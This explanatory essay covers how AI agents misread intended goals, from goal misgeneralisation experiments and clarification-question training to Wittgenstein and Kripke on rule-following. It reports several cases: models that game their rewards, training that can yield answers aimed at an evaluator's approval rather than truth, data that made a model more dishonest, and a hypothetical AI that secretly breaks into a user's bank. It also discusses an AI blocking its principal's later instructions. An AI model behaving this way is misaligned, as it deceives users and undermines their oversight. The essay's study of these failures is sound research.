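The problem is more serious when the environment changes. Suppose the manager values a successful archiving job at 10 and a failed one at −20, and one job in ten fails. Running a job is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. A reward function that gives 5 for success and 25 for failure also averages 7, so an agent that only sees when the manager runs jobs can't tell the two apart. On a less reliable server where half the jobs fail, the manager's average is −5, so the manager would stop. The second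 function's average is 15, so an agent that had learned it would keep running jobs. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, a reward function learned this way can imply any values. Their result requires the reward to depend on what an action leads to and not just on the action itself.

A manager who directly compared a success with a failure would settle the matter. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of evidence reduces the ambiguity whenever neither already contains all the information in the other. But they found that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so gathering evidence from several environments may help more. All their results assume unlimited data, which is far more than a manager supplies by typing "keep going" once an hour.

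### When training leaves the goal open

An agent that reasons with probabilities can treat both A and B as possible, but training by reward usually produces a system that behaves as if it had one goal. People may not find out which one until the situation changes. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations, using agents that learned to play simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but ran to the end and mostly ignored the coin. When they made the end wall passable, the agent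 kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training had been both yellow and a line, so the agent's training could not distinguish colour from shape, much as the photographs in the tank parable could not distinguish tanks from cloudy weather.

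In CoinRun, agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area where it could be, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

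Developers also have to know which variety to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that a wrong goal can be nearly optimal in training if the situations that expose it are rare. If one file in a thousand belongs to a live project, an agent that wrongly moves such files loses very little reward. The paper proposes training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which gives the rare cases more weight. This works only if the reward is correct in those cases, so someone still has to know that live files should stay where they are.

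Even correct feedback can fail to distinguish the intended goal from the goal of getting approval. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied systems trained to answer questions by an evaluator who marks the answers. If the evaluator never errs in training but would err elsewhere, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator will accept" get the same marks in training. The researchers proved that a training method with no preference between equally capable systems may produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system ends up giving the answers the evaluator will accept. On the drive, the rival to A, B and C is "do whatever gets a 'keep going'", and no approval could be evidence against it. Real training methods do have preferences, so the theorem shows that training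 could produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator will accept, but not how likely this is.

### Language models

Language models can misgeneralise in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a counterpart of CoinRun from multiple-choice maths problems. Every rewarded answer was correct, but it was also always the first option. They then tested the models on problems with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it picked the first option 94% of the time, up from 26%. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept solving the problems, although across all the models, size alone did not predict which ones would default to the first option.

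Some of the models could still do the maths. In between 19% and 66% of its answers, depending on the method of checking, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right result in its reasoning but chose the wrong option. The habit also spread to other subjects. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful act 84% of the time when it came first and never when it came second.

Further training on shuffled problems restored some models, but two of the three trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the first option about 84% of the time on 50 general-knowledge questions. A developer who tested only the maths could miss this. These models are small by 2026 standards, and a reward that always favours one position is cruder than most real mistakes.

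Language models have an advantage over the agent in CoinRun because they have read a great deal of human writing. A model that has read many complaints about colleagues who broke live projects might start at 20 to 1 in favour of B, and the approvals so far would not change those odds. The model can thus use what it learned from text to answer the questions that feedback leaves open. This helps if the manager is typical, but not if the manager has an unusual reason to move live files, such as a plan to cancel the projects on Friday.

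Text can also supply many of the shared assumptions about what people want and when they make mistakes. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because writing is behaviour too. "I regret deleting that folder" is evidence of what the writer wanted only if people mostly mean what they write. That assumption is mild, and people rely on it with each other, but the observer has to start with it.

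A model may also have information about what people want without being trained to act on it. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, an OpenAI study from March 2026, describes an attempt to shape a model's expectations before its main reasoning training. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on as many about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the first two mostly scored alike, and when the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. The researchers tried only one kind of document, so other kinds might have a more lasting effect.

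Developers also struggle to predict what a model will learn from its training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for ordinary-looking data that changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. The search found 6,575 such datasets, but because it targeted surprising data, it doesn't show how often ordinary data has such effects. The paper also mentions a real case in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest. When machine learning researchers examined 64 of the datasets and tried to predict a side effect, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86% of trials on the same datasets, so developers may get better warning from another model than from reading the data themselves.

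## How can an agent tell what to ask?

After the manager's approvals, the agent on the project drive assigns probability 0.625 to A (free space) and 0.375 to B (archive finished projects). The next file is large and belongs to a live project, and the agent cannot learn from more approvals of the same kind whether to move it. The manager could answer in one sentence but would have to stop working to read the question, so the agent has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption.

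### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the result an agent can expect if it hears the answer before it acts, minus the result it can expect if it acts now. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used a formula that comes to this:

*V* = E[max E(*U* | answer)] − max E(*U*)

Here *U* measures how well the outcome serves the person, E is an average weighted by probability, and "max" means the agent takes the best action available. Asking has value only because, in the first term, the agent can choose a different action for each answer.

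Suppose moving the live project's file is worth 10 to the manager under A, but −40 under B, because the project's team loses a day's work. Leaving it is worth 0 under both. (This assumes a common scale for the two goals.) Without an answer, moving the file has an expected value of 0.625 × 10 − 0.375 × 40 = −8.75, so the agent should leave it and get 0. With a truthful answer, the agent would move the file under A and leave it under B, for an expected value of 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 0 = 6.25. The answer is worth the difference, 6.25 − 0 = 6.25.

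Now suppose the agent can restore the file as soon as the team complains, so a wrong move loses only 4. Moving the file without asking then has an expected result of 0.625 × 10 − 0.375 × 4 = 4.75. The answer raises this to 6.25, a gain of 1.5. If the manager loses 2 by dealing with the question, the agent should ask in the first case and move the file without asking in the second.

| The next file | Best expected result without asking | With a truthful answer | Value of the answer |
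|---|---|---|---|
| Live project, move is permanent (−40 under B) | 0, by leaving it | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Live project, agent can undo the move (−4 under B) | 4.75, by moving it | 6.25 | 1.5 |
| Finished project (+10 under A and B) | 10, by moving it | 10 | 0 |

Only the consequences differ from row to row. The agent is equally unsure of the goal in each row, so learning whether it is A or B would always provide 0.95 bits of information.

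The answer becomes more valuable as a wrong move becomes more harmful, until the harm reaches about 17. Beyond that, an agent that can't ask will leave the file alone, so the answer's value stays at 6.25 however much worse the harm gets. A cautious agent can therefore avoid disaster without asking, but only by leaving every doubtful file where it is, even when the manager probably wants the space. If a step is easy to undo, the agent can also take it and learn from the manager's reaction, but the reaction to a permanent step comes too late to prevent harm.

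A question is worth more when its answer covers many cases. If the agent can undo each move, "Should I move this one?" is worth 1.5, but "Should I move large files from live projects?" is worth 30 if the drive holds twenty such files. The value also depends on how reliable the answer is. When a move is permanent, an answer that is wrong one time in ten is worth about 4.1 instead of 6.25. If the manager is right less than about 71% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because the agent should leave the file even after hearing "yes".

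### Noticing that there is something to ask

The calculation only works if the agent has thought of B and given it a reasonable probability. An agent that gave A a probability of 0.97 would value the answer at 1.2 and move the file without asking, even though a mistake would mean a loss of 40. An agent that had never considered B would see no value in the question.

Soares called the missing skill ambiguity identification. The usual illustration is a story, probably a legend, about a tank classifier that learned to tell bright photographs from dark ones. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, versions of the story go back to at least 1992 and differ on whether the program had picked up the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The likely source is a conference in the 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked whether a network might only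 have learned to recognise bright pictures. The network's researchers had apparently chosen their pictures to avoid that problem.

The mistake does happen, though. The same essay quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, on a machine that seemed to distinguish Bach's chorales from students' exercises but was relying on the notes in one corner of the page. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level made a similar mistake.

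A person who looked at the tank photographs could have asked whether the labels were about tanks or weather. Taylor and colleagues discussed methods that might lead a program to do the same. In active learning, a program keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and asks a person to label a new example on which the hypotheses disagree. For the tank classifier, this could be a tank photographed in the other kind of weather. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning is stricter, because the program answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree and otherwise passes the case to a person. Under certain conditions, the program makes no serious mistakes and asks only a limited number of questions.

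A KWIK agent that was considering both A and B would stop at the live project's file and ask. But if it was considering only versions of A that differed on how large a file has to be, it would move the file as soon as they all agreed it was large enough. The guarantee holds only if one of the agent's hypotheses is correct, and when Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016, researchers had efficient methods only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists. One variant partly relaxes the need for a correct hypothesis, but the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features in the data.

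The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described how a learner could ask many questions and still not learn what its user meant. In his version of the story, the tanks appear on sunny days. Brightness is a simple concept, so the classifier would probably learn it first. If it then asked about borderline cases of brightness, it might show the user random patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The user, not knowing why the classifier was asking, would truthfully reply that these were not tanks, and the classifier would conclude that a picture has to be very bright to contain one. The answers would refine its idea of how bright a picture must be without testing whether brightness was the right concept.

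The agent on the drive would do the same if it asked whether a 2-gigabyte file was large enough to move, and then asked about a 1-gigabyte file. A manager who wanted B might answer both questions while thinking only of finished projects. Yudkowsky wanted the learner to notice when the user could plausibly have meant more than one thing.

A learner that looks for other ways to interpret its examples can find too many. Soares imagined a system that learns from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things in the examples need to have brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. The examples don't settle any of these questions, and it may not be obvious to the system that people care much more about brains than about mountains.

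Cognitive science offers part of a solution. A child who hears the word "horse" used for three different horses rarely takes it to mean "animal". If the word meant "animal", it would be a strange coincidence that all three examples were horses. The child also doesn't take it to mean "any horse except a Clydesdale", which fits the examples just as well but is an unlikely meaning for a common word. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and his colleagues explained both judgments with Bayes' rule, the first through the probability of the examples given each meaning and the second through the prior probability of each meaning. A learner could use the same two tests to decide which ambiguities deserve a question. It would still have to learn a sensible prior, including that brains matter more than wind.

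One reply to Yudkowsky was that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could see when two hypotheses needed telling apart, because it could predict what a person would say about a new picture that the hypotheses classify differently. The remaining problem would be motivation, since the system would have to care about the person's answer. Language models have strengthened this reply, since their training text gives them a fair idea of which differences people usually care about.

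The objection to this reply was that it could be circular. If a system has to learn from examples what a "user" is and what it means for a user to "want" something, it can't rely on those concepts while it is still learning them. It could learn the easier concepts first and use them to learn the harder ones, but its designers would need to be very confident in the early ones. The objection is weaker for a language model that already has a workable idea of a user, and whether the agent would want a true answer then matters more.

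### Dividing up the possibilities

A language model can write its own list of possible interpretations and use it to choose a question. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) defines a task as ambiguous if some solutions meet every stated requirement but are not what the person wants. For example, a function that searches a list for an item could return the item's position or only report whether the item is there.

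In their method, the model first writes several candidate solutions and questions. For each solution, it works out what the answer to each question would be if that solution were right. It then asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly. It adds the person's reply to the instructions and starts again with the solutions that still fit.

The preference for an even split comes from Bayesian experimental design, the study of which experiment to run when each one takes time or money. The expected information gain of a question is how much its answer reduces uncertainty on average. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all *N* candidates as equally likely. If answer *a* would leave *n*ₐ of them, the average remaining uncertainty is the sum of (*n*ₐ/*N*) log *n*ₐ over the possible answers. For a given number of possible answers, this is lowest when the groups are the same size. With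 20 candidates, a yes-or-no question that splits them 10 and 10 provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them 18 and 2 provides about 0.47. A question with more possible answers can provide more, but at the extreme the person has to read a list of every candidate.

An agent may choose better questions if it ignores the model's own estimate of which solution is most likely, because that estimate reflects what people in general want and may be wrong about this person. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* includes an experiment with the game of 20 Questions, shortened to 10, with 15 secret animals. Choosing questions that split the possible animals evenly led to better guesses than weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities or asking the model outright for a good question. In programming tasks with up to four questions, the even-split method produced more programs that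 passed hidden tests.

The advantage was smaller for the more capable models. The strongest model tested, GPT-4o mini, is now old, so current models may gain less from the procedure. Kobalczyk and colleagues also left open how an agent can tell that a task is ambiguous, and how it can tell when it has asked enough questions.

Sampling solutions doesn't remove the problem that Yudkowsky described. If all 20 plans for the drive free up space and differ only in which files count as large, the question that splits them most evenly will be about file size. The method also doesn't account for how much each difference matters. If ten plans name the new folder "old" and ten name it "archive", asking about the name provides 1 bit, the same as asking whether to move live files when the plans split evenly on that.

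### Rewarding useful questions

Language models learn mainly to answer questions. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), their usual training gives them little guidance on when to ask one instead. Several research groups have tried to supply this guidance with extra training.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about company finances. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about the size of a loss when the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for a correct final answer and adds two rewards for asking.

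The reward for how to ask depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, with a larger increase earning a larger reward. A fixed copy of the original model calculates this probability with and without the reply in the conversation. A vague request for more context earns little because the user just repeats the question, whereas asking which period the user means earns more because the user replies with the year. The reward for when to ask depends on whether the question is ambiguous. If it is, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the question is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing extra for answering directly.

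The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Version | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Chooses, with instructions but no training | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
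| Trained to imitate example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

Both rewards contributed. Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions. Without the reward for how to ask, it still asked about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were worse (0.70 against 0.77). The overall score also fell, to 0.61, when the researchers let the model that judged the replies change during training instead of using a fixed copy.

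The trained model still asked for clarification too often. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. The same training worked better on another model, Gemma-2-9B, which did so for 81% of the ambiguous questions and 3% of the clear ones, making about one in six of its requests unnecessary. Both models were trained with labels that marked which questions were ambiguous, and ordinary instructions don't come with such labels.

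CIGAsk's reward for how to ask measures how much a reply helps the fixed copy, which may differ from how much it helps the agent in training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, instead measure how much a question improves the agent's own results. They illustrate the difference between information and value with an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive could determine which flight to pick.

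CLEAT measures the value of a question by trying it out. The researchers take one point in a conversation, with one hidden goal, and let the agent continue from there several times. In some runs it begins by asking about a particular matter, such as the budget. In others it proceeds as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The question's value is the average result of the first group of runs minus that of the second. The standard formula assumes that the agent makes the best use of the answer. A real agent may ignore or misuse the answer, so by this measure a question can have a negative value even if answering it is no burden to the user.

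A small separate model learns to predict these values, and the agent asks only if the prediction is above zero. The agent trains at the same time, and as it improves, it may use answers better or need them less, so the researchers keep measuring the values and updating the predictor. When they stopped updating it after an initial period, results fell by 1 to 7 points.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and compared CLEAT with 13 other approaches in ten settings. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten, but in three its lead was only about a point, less than the variation between training runs. On travel planning it succeeded in 64% of tasks, against 50% for the best alternative and 27% for the untrained model. The researchers also used information gain to decide which questions the agent should practise. This worked better than no guidance in four of six settings and worse in the other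 two, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

CLEAT avoids much of the problem of noticing what to ask, because a fixed component gives the agent a list of the questions it can ask. If "is the project still running?" were not on the list, the agent could not learn the answer.

### Asking with few questions

People will answer only so many questions. M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to learn as much as it could from a limited number in conversations about pictures. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote what was left as an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the missing details that it included.

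With one question for each missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model recovered 78%. When they couldn't ask questions, they recovered 15% and 14%, so training had improved the model's questions but not its guesses. When the trained model could choose when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details than it did with a fixed number of questions.

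Asking about something important doesn't help if the person can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied importance and answerability in software bug reports. They had a language model rewrite reports to leave out certain kinds of information, then gave 700 of the rewritten reports to a coding agent. It fixed 24% of the bugs, compared with 44% when it had the full reports. Information about the error itself, such as an error message, appeared to matter most, followed by details of how to carry out the fix. A description of what the program should do instead appeared to matter less. This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap, but it suggests that the agent often needed facts about the program more than a description of the goal.

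A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the rewritten one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as the record a program prints when it crashes. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's inner workings. It also helped to ask for something small, such as a ten-line script that reproduces the fault, instead of a description of the whole system.

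Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask answerable questions about the kinds of information that had mattered most. It lost reward for asking about things the report already stated and for relying on stock questions.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
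| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The test used 250 reports, so CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 in bugs fixed amounts to three reports. Its main advantage is that it asks fewer questions, though OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5. Without the reward for answerability, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. Even the full version of CLARITI scored only 0.37 for answerability, about the same as GPT-5.

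### What simulated users leave untested

In all four projects, language models stood in for users during training or testing, usually with the complete request in front of them and instructions to answer only what the agent asked. The quality of these stand-ins can matter. Li and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o as the user. A model with 7 billion parameters worked nearly as well, but with a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of ambiguous questions that CIGAsk asked about fell from 87% to 46%. In a check of eight conversations, the 7-billion-parameter model's replies matched the user's supposed meaning in all eight, and the 3-billion-parameter model's in only one. An agent that learned from a careless manager's replies might also ask less often.

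Simulated users also lose patience differently from real ones. M R and colleagues simulated an impatient user who stopped answering after a random number of questions. Training with this user had no clear benefit, even when the trained model then faced the same kind of user.

They also ran a preregistered experiment with 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9, and took 440 seconds instead of 534. Answering questions brought the picture closer to the photograph, and this improvement was nearly twice as large with the trained model, on the researchers' measure of similarity. Its questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more each time. The researchers suspect that people stopped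 once they felt they had said enough, which the simulated user could not do.

This is good evidence that skills learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones, at least for pictures. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they had something definite and unchanging to describe. The bug reports were similar, because the researchers had removed part of a full report, so someone had already written down the information the agent needed to recover.

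Kobalczyk and colleagues treated "I don't know" as random noise and left it out of their calculations. None of these experiments tested what a trained agent does when the person has not yet decided.

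## Does an explanation in words settle what was meant?

If the manager of the project drive says to move "just the dead stuff", the agent can ask what "dead" means. The manager might answer "the finished projects". That helps, but a project may count as finished when the work stops, when the client pays or when someone closes its record in the database. If the agent asks which of these the manager means, the answer will be another sentence that may also have more than one meaning.

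Each explanation is another instruction that the agent has to interpret. If understanding an instruction always required an explanation, the agent would need an explanation of the explanation, without end. Philosophers call this a regress. People do understand each other, so something must stop the regress, and an artificial learner needs the same thing.

### The pupil who adds two

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a teacher who teaches a pupil to write number series. Given the order "+1", the pupil writes the natural numbers, and he passes tests on similar orders up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him he was meant to add two and should look at how he began the series. The pupil answers that he thought this was how he was meant to do it,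 or he points to the series and says he went on in the same way.

Wittgenstein remarked that repeating the old examples and explanations would be no use. The examples all come from below 1000, where the pupil's rule and the teacher's give the same numbers, so they can't show him his mistake. The explanations fail because he understands "add two" as other people would understand an order to go up in twos as far as 1000, then in fours as far as 2000, then in sixes. If the teacher tells him to do the same thing every time, he can agree and write 1004 again, because for him 1002 would be the change. Wittgenstein compared him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

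The teacher could tell the pupil to write 1002. That would correct this step, but he might depart from the rule again at 5000, and no finite list of corrections covers every number.

The teacher may feel that what they had in mind when giving the order already settled the matter. Wittgenstein asked whether the teacher also had in mind that the pupil should write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. Nobody thinks of all these steps. Wittgenstein suggested that "I already knew he ought to write 1002" means something like "if you had asked me, I would have said 1002". In another of his examples, someone says "show the children a game" and later finds the children gambling with dice. The speaker objects that this wasn't the sort of game they meant, but they need not have thought of dice beforehand. A manager who says "I didn't mean live projects" can likewise be sincere without having thought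 about live projects.

### Kripke's sceptic

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke developed these remarks into a more radical argument. He offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", a phrase the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes, and many philosophers doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out as follows. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

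*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, they should answer 5 to stay consistent with what they meant before. All their past sums fit both functions. They might reply that they learned a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can also give the words of that rule a strange reading.

The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind and behaviour, and asks which of the facts available to them makes "plus" mean plus. Kripke considered many candidates, including mental images and distinctive feelings, and found that none worked. The sceptic concludes that nobody means anything by any word, which Kripke called "insane and intolerable".

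An agent trying to learn what its manager meant would need to respond differently when it lacks evidence than when there is no fact to learn. If it lacks evidence, it can look for more, within the limits that the unidentifiability theorems describe. But perhaps nothing settles whether "dead" covered a paused project, because the manager had never considered one. In that case the agent has nothing to discover, and the manager has to decide. Wittgenstein thought it almost more correct to say that each step in the series needs a new decision than to say that it needs an intuition.

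### What stops the regress?

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was to look at the community instead of the individual speaker. People say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. This practice is useful because a shopper who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts in the usual way. By this standard, an AI would understand "finished" if it kept applying the word as the people around it do. But the pupil also agreed with everyone until he reached 1000, so testers would have to go well beyond routine cases. The philosopher Paul Boghossian objected that such accounts undermine themselves, because judging whether Jones agrees with others involves following a rule, and the account starts by denying that there are facts about which rule anyone follows.

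Another reply is that what people mean depends on their dispositions, or what they would say in various circumstances. An agent could then learn what "finished" means by predicting which projects the manager would call finished. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if her dispositions determine what she means, 28 is the correct answer to the question as she understands it. Jared Warren, who defends this view, counts only what people would say in normal conditions, such as when they are not drunk or exhausted. This would help an agent whose manager is tired, but not one whose manager always misreads the same column of the project database. An agent that predicted that manager's answers perfectly would repeat the error. It faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what people want from how they choose,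 applied here to what people mean by their words.

Dispositions also cover only a limited range of cases. Nobody is disposed to give the correct sum of two numbers too long for any brain to take in, and a manager may have no settled response to a storage plan too complicated to follow.

According to *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, people can communicate even if Kripke's sceptic is right that words have no correct uses, because meaning can consist in agreement between people's dispositions. Such agreement would be enough for much of the agent's work. The agent needs to sort the files on this drive as the manager would, even if the two would disagree about other files. But agreement would not be enough if the manager sorted some of the files on the drive wrongly and regretted it later.

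Wittgenstein's own reply was that the regress starts from the mistaken assumption that people always understand a rule by interpreting it, which for him meant replacing one expression of the rule with another. He concluded that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show it when they obey the rule or go against it. A walker doesn't need a second sign to explain which end of a signpost to follow, because the walker has learned to respond to signposts and there is a custom of using them. Later philosophers, including John McDowell and Alexander Miller, developed this idea. Others think it doesn't explain how a rule guides anyone, and Crispin Wright concluded that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us.

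Wittgenstein also denied that every imaginable doubt is a real one. He described someone who always checks for an abyss behind the front door before stepping through it. That person might be right one day, but this gives nobody else a reason to check. Whether a particular signpost leaves room for doubt is a question of fact, and the same is true of the word "finished". If everyone in the manager's office uses it for projects with a closed record, an agent that has learned this doesn't need to ask what the manager means by it.

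This reply is the most encouraging for an artificial learner because, on this view, understanding results from training. A language model can respond to "archive the finished projects" without looking up a definition, an ability it acquired from a vast record of how people use words. The regress doesn't show that a machine can't learn this way. But training also relies on the learner and the teacher finding the same things natural, such as looking where a finger points. Children mostly share these reactions with the adults who teach them, but a machine may not. The CoinRun agent generalized from its training by running to the end of the level, which its trainers did not intend. More explanation may not close such a gap, because the learner must also react to the explanation in the usual way.

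### When the listener misses the ambiguity

Alignment researchers ran into a practical version of this problem when discussing whether an AI could safely learn to be corrigible. Paul Christiano had proposed training an AI with a human overseer who breaks each hard task into subtasks, gives them to copies of the current AI and combines their answers. A new AI then learns to imitate this process, and the cycle repeats. To protect the overseer from inputs that might mislead or manipulate them, Christiano was willing to make the subtasks very small.

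One critic compared understanding a request to translation. Translators know much more about a language than they can state, and they can use this knowledge only when they see whole sentences in context. Many sentences have several meanings, and a listener with a shallow grasp of the language often can't see that they do. An overseer who saw only fragments would therefore read them too literally, and wouldn't ask for clarification because nothing would seem unclear.

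Any agent that delegates could lose context like this. Suppose the agent on the drive passes part of the job to a second agent as "move every file over 1 gigabyte to cheap storage". The instruction looks clear, but it leaves out the words "old project drive", so the second agent has no reason to ask about live projects.

Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning couldn't reliably detect ambiguity. He hoped it would get better at this as the system became more capable, partly by drawing on outside sources such as texts and people. The critic replied that this only replaced one problem with another, since learning from people in large pieces risked corrupting them, and small pieces would leave out necessary context.

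They also disagreed about how much harm a misunderstanding would do. The critic imagined an AI that is told to make money and secretly breaks into the user's bank, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which a capable agent would probably avoid. He thought it would not make the AI incorrigible, because the AI had not set out to prevent the user from correcting it.

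The discussion itself produced a misunderstanding. Christiano had given an example of an AI that asks which behaviour is best according to its representation of the user's values. He meant this as an example of a mistake, because such an AI has no reason to find out more about what the user wants. The critic assumed that the representation already allowed for uncertainty, and so thought Christiano was making a different point. This came to light only when a third person asked about the example. The critic guessed that more than 80% of readers had also been confused. People can therefore miss an ambiguity for reasons other than shallow understanding. Further questions about the example cleared up much of the confusion, though Christiano suspected that his clarification had also been misunderstood.

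### Do what I mean, and check

The opposing view is that AI now understands everyday requests well enough for people to build on this ability. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observed that GPT-4 generally did what he intended, even when he had literally asked for something else. Much stronger models have followed. Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, estimated that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, and thought that careful questioning and internal reviews could prevent much of the remaining misunderstanding.

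Herd proposed building advanced AI whose central goal is to "do what I mean and check". It would follow its principals' instructions as they meant them, and check with them before doing anything consequential. It would try to work out only what people tend to mean by what they say, not what they want deep down. Herd expects this to be much simpler than working out what is best for humanity over an unlimited future.

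The model to follow is a good employee. When first asked to prepare a report, this employee repeats back which report is wanted, where the information will come from and when the report will be ready. If the task is to sell more of one product, the employee doesn't take sales from another to do it, because the boss might not want that. If the boss seems to need a holiday, the employee asks before arranging a month's cover. The employee also avoids making later instructions hard to follow, for example by spending the whole budget for a new European division before the boss has seen the plan.

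Whether a check works depends on how the agent words it. Suppose the agent writes, "I'm going to move the large files from the old projects. OK?" The manager may say yes while thinking of finished projects, because the agent has repeated the ambiguous word "old". The agent would get a more useful answer by writing, "This includes 12 files from a project whose team saved changes yesterday." The manager then has to answer about a particular case. Wittgenstein thought that when people say "I already knew" what they meant, they mean that they would have given a certain answer if asked about such a case. The manager's answer covers only that case and others like it, but the agent can ask again when a new kind of file appears. Similarly, the pupil's teacher can't rule out every misreading in advance but can correct each one while watching.

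The agent still has to recognise when to check, and it won't if it sees a live project's file as just another large file. Another participant in the discussion with Christiano thought that an AI could learn which actions its principal would consider high-impact only if it saw the world in much the same terms. They compared this to a founder who hands a company to an executive with more business experience but very different taste. Christiano disagreed with several steps of this argument, and replied that an AI could fail to recognise an important decision without becoming incorrigible.

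Herd also acknowledged that an AI that took following instructions to an extreme might prevent its principal from giving a second instruction, so that nothing could interrupt the first. His remedy is to ask the AI, while it is still too weak to do serious harm, how it would interpret various commands, and to re-engineer it if necessary. This works only if AI improves fairly slowly. Herd later judged the approach harder than he first suggested, though still probably easier than giving an AI human values.

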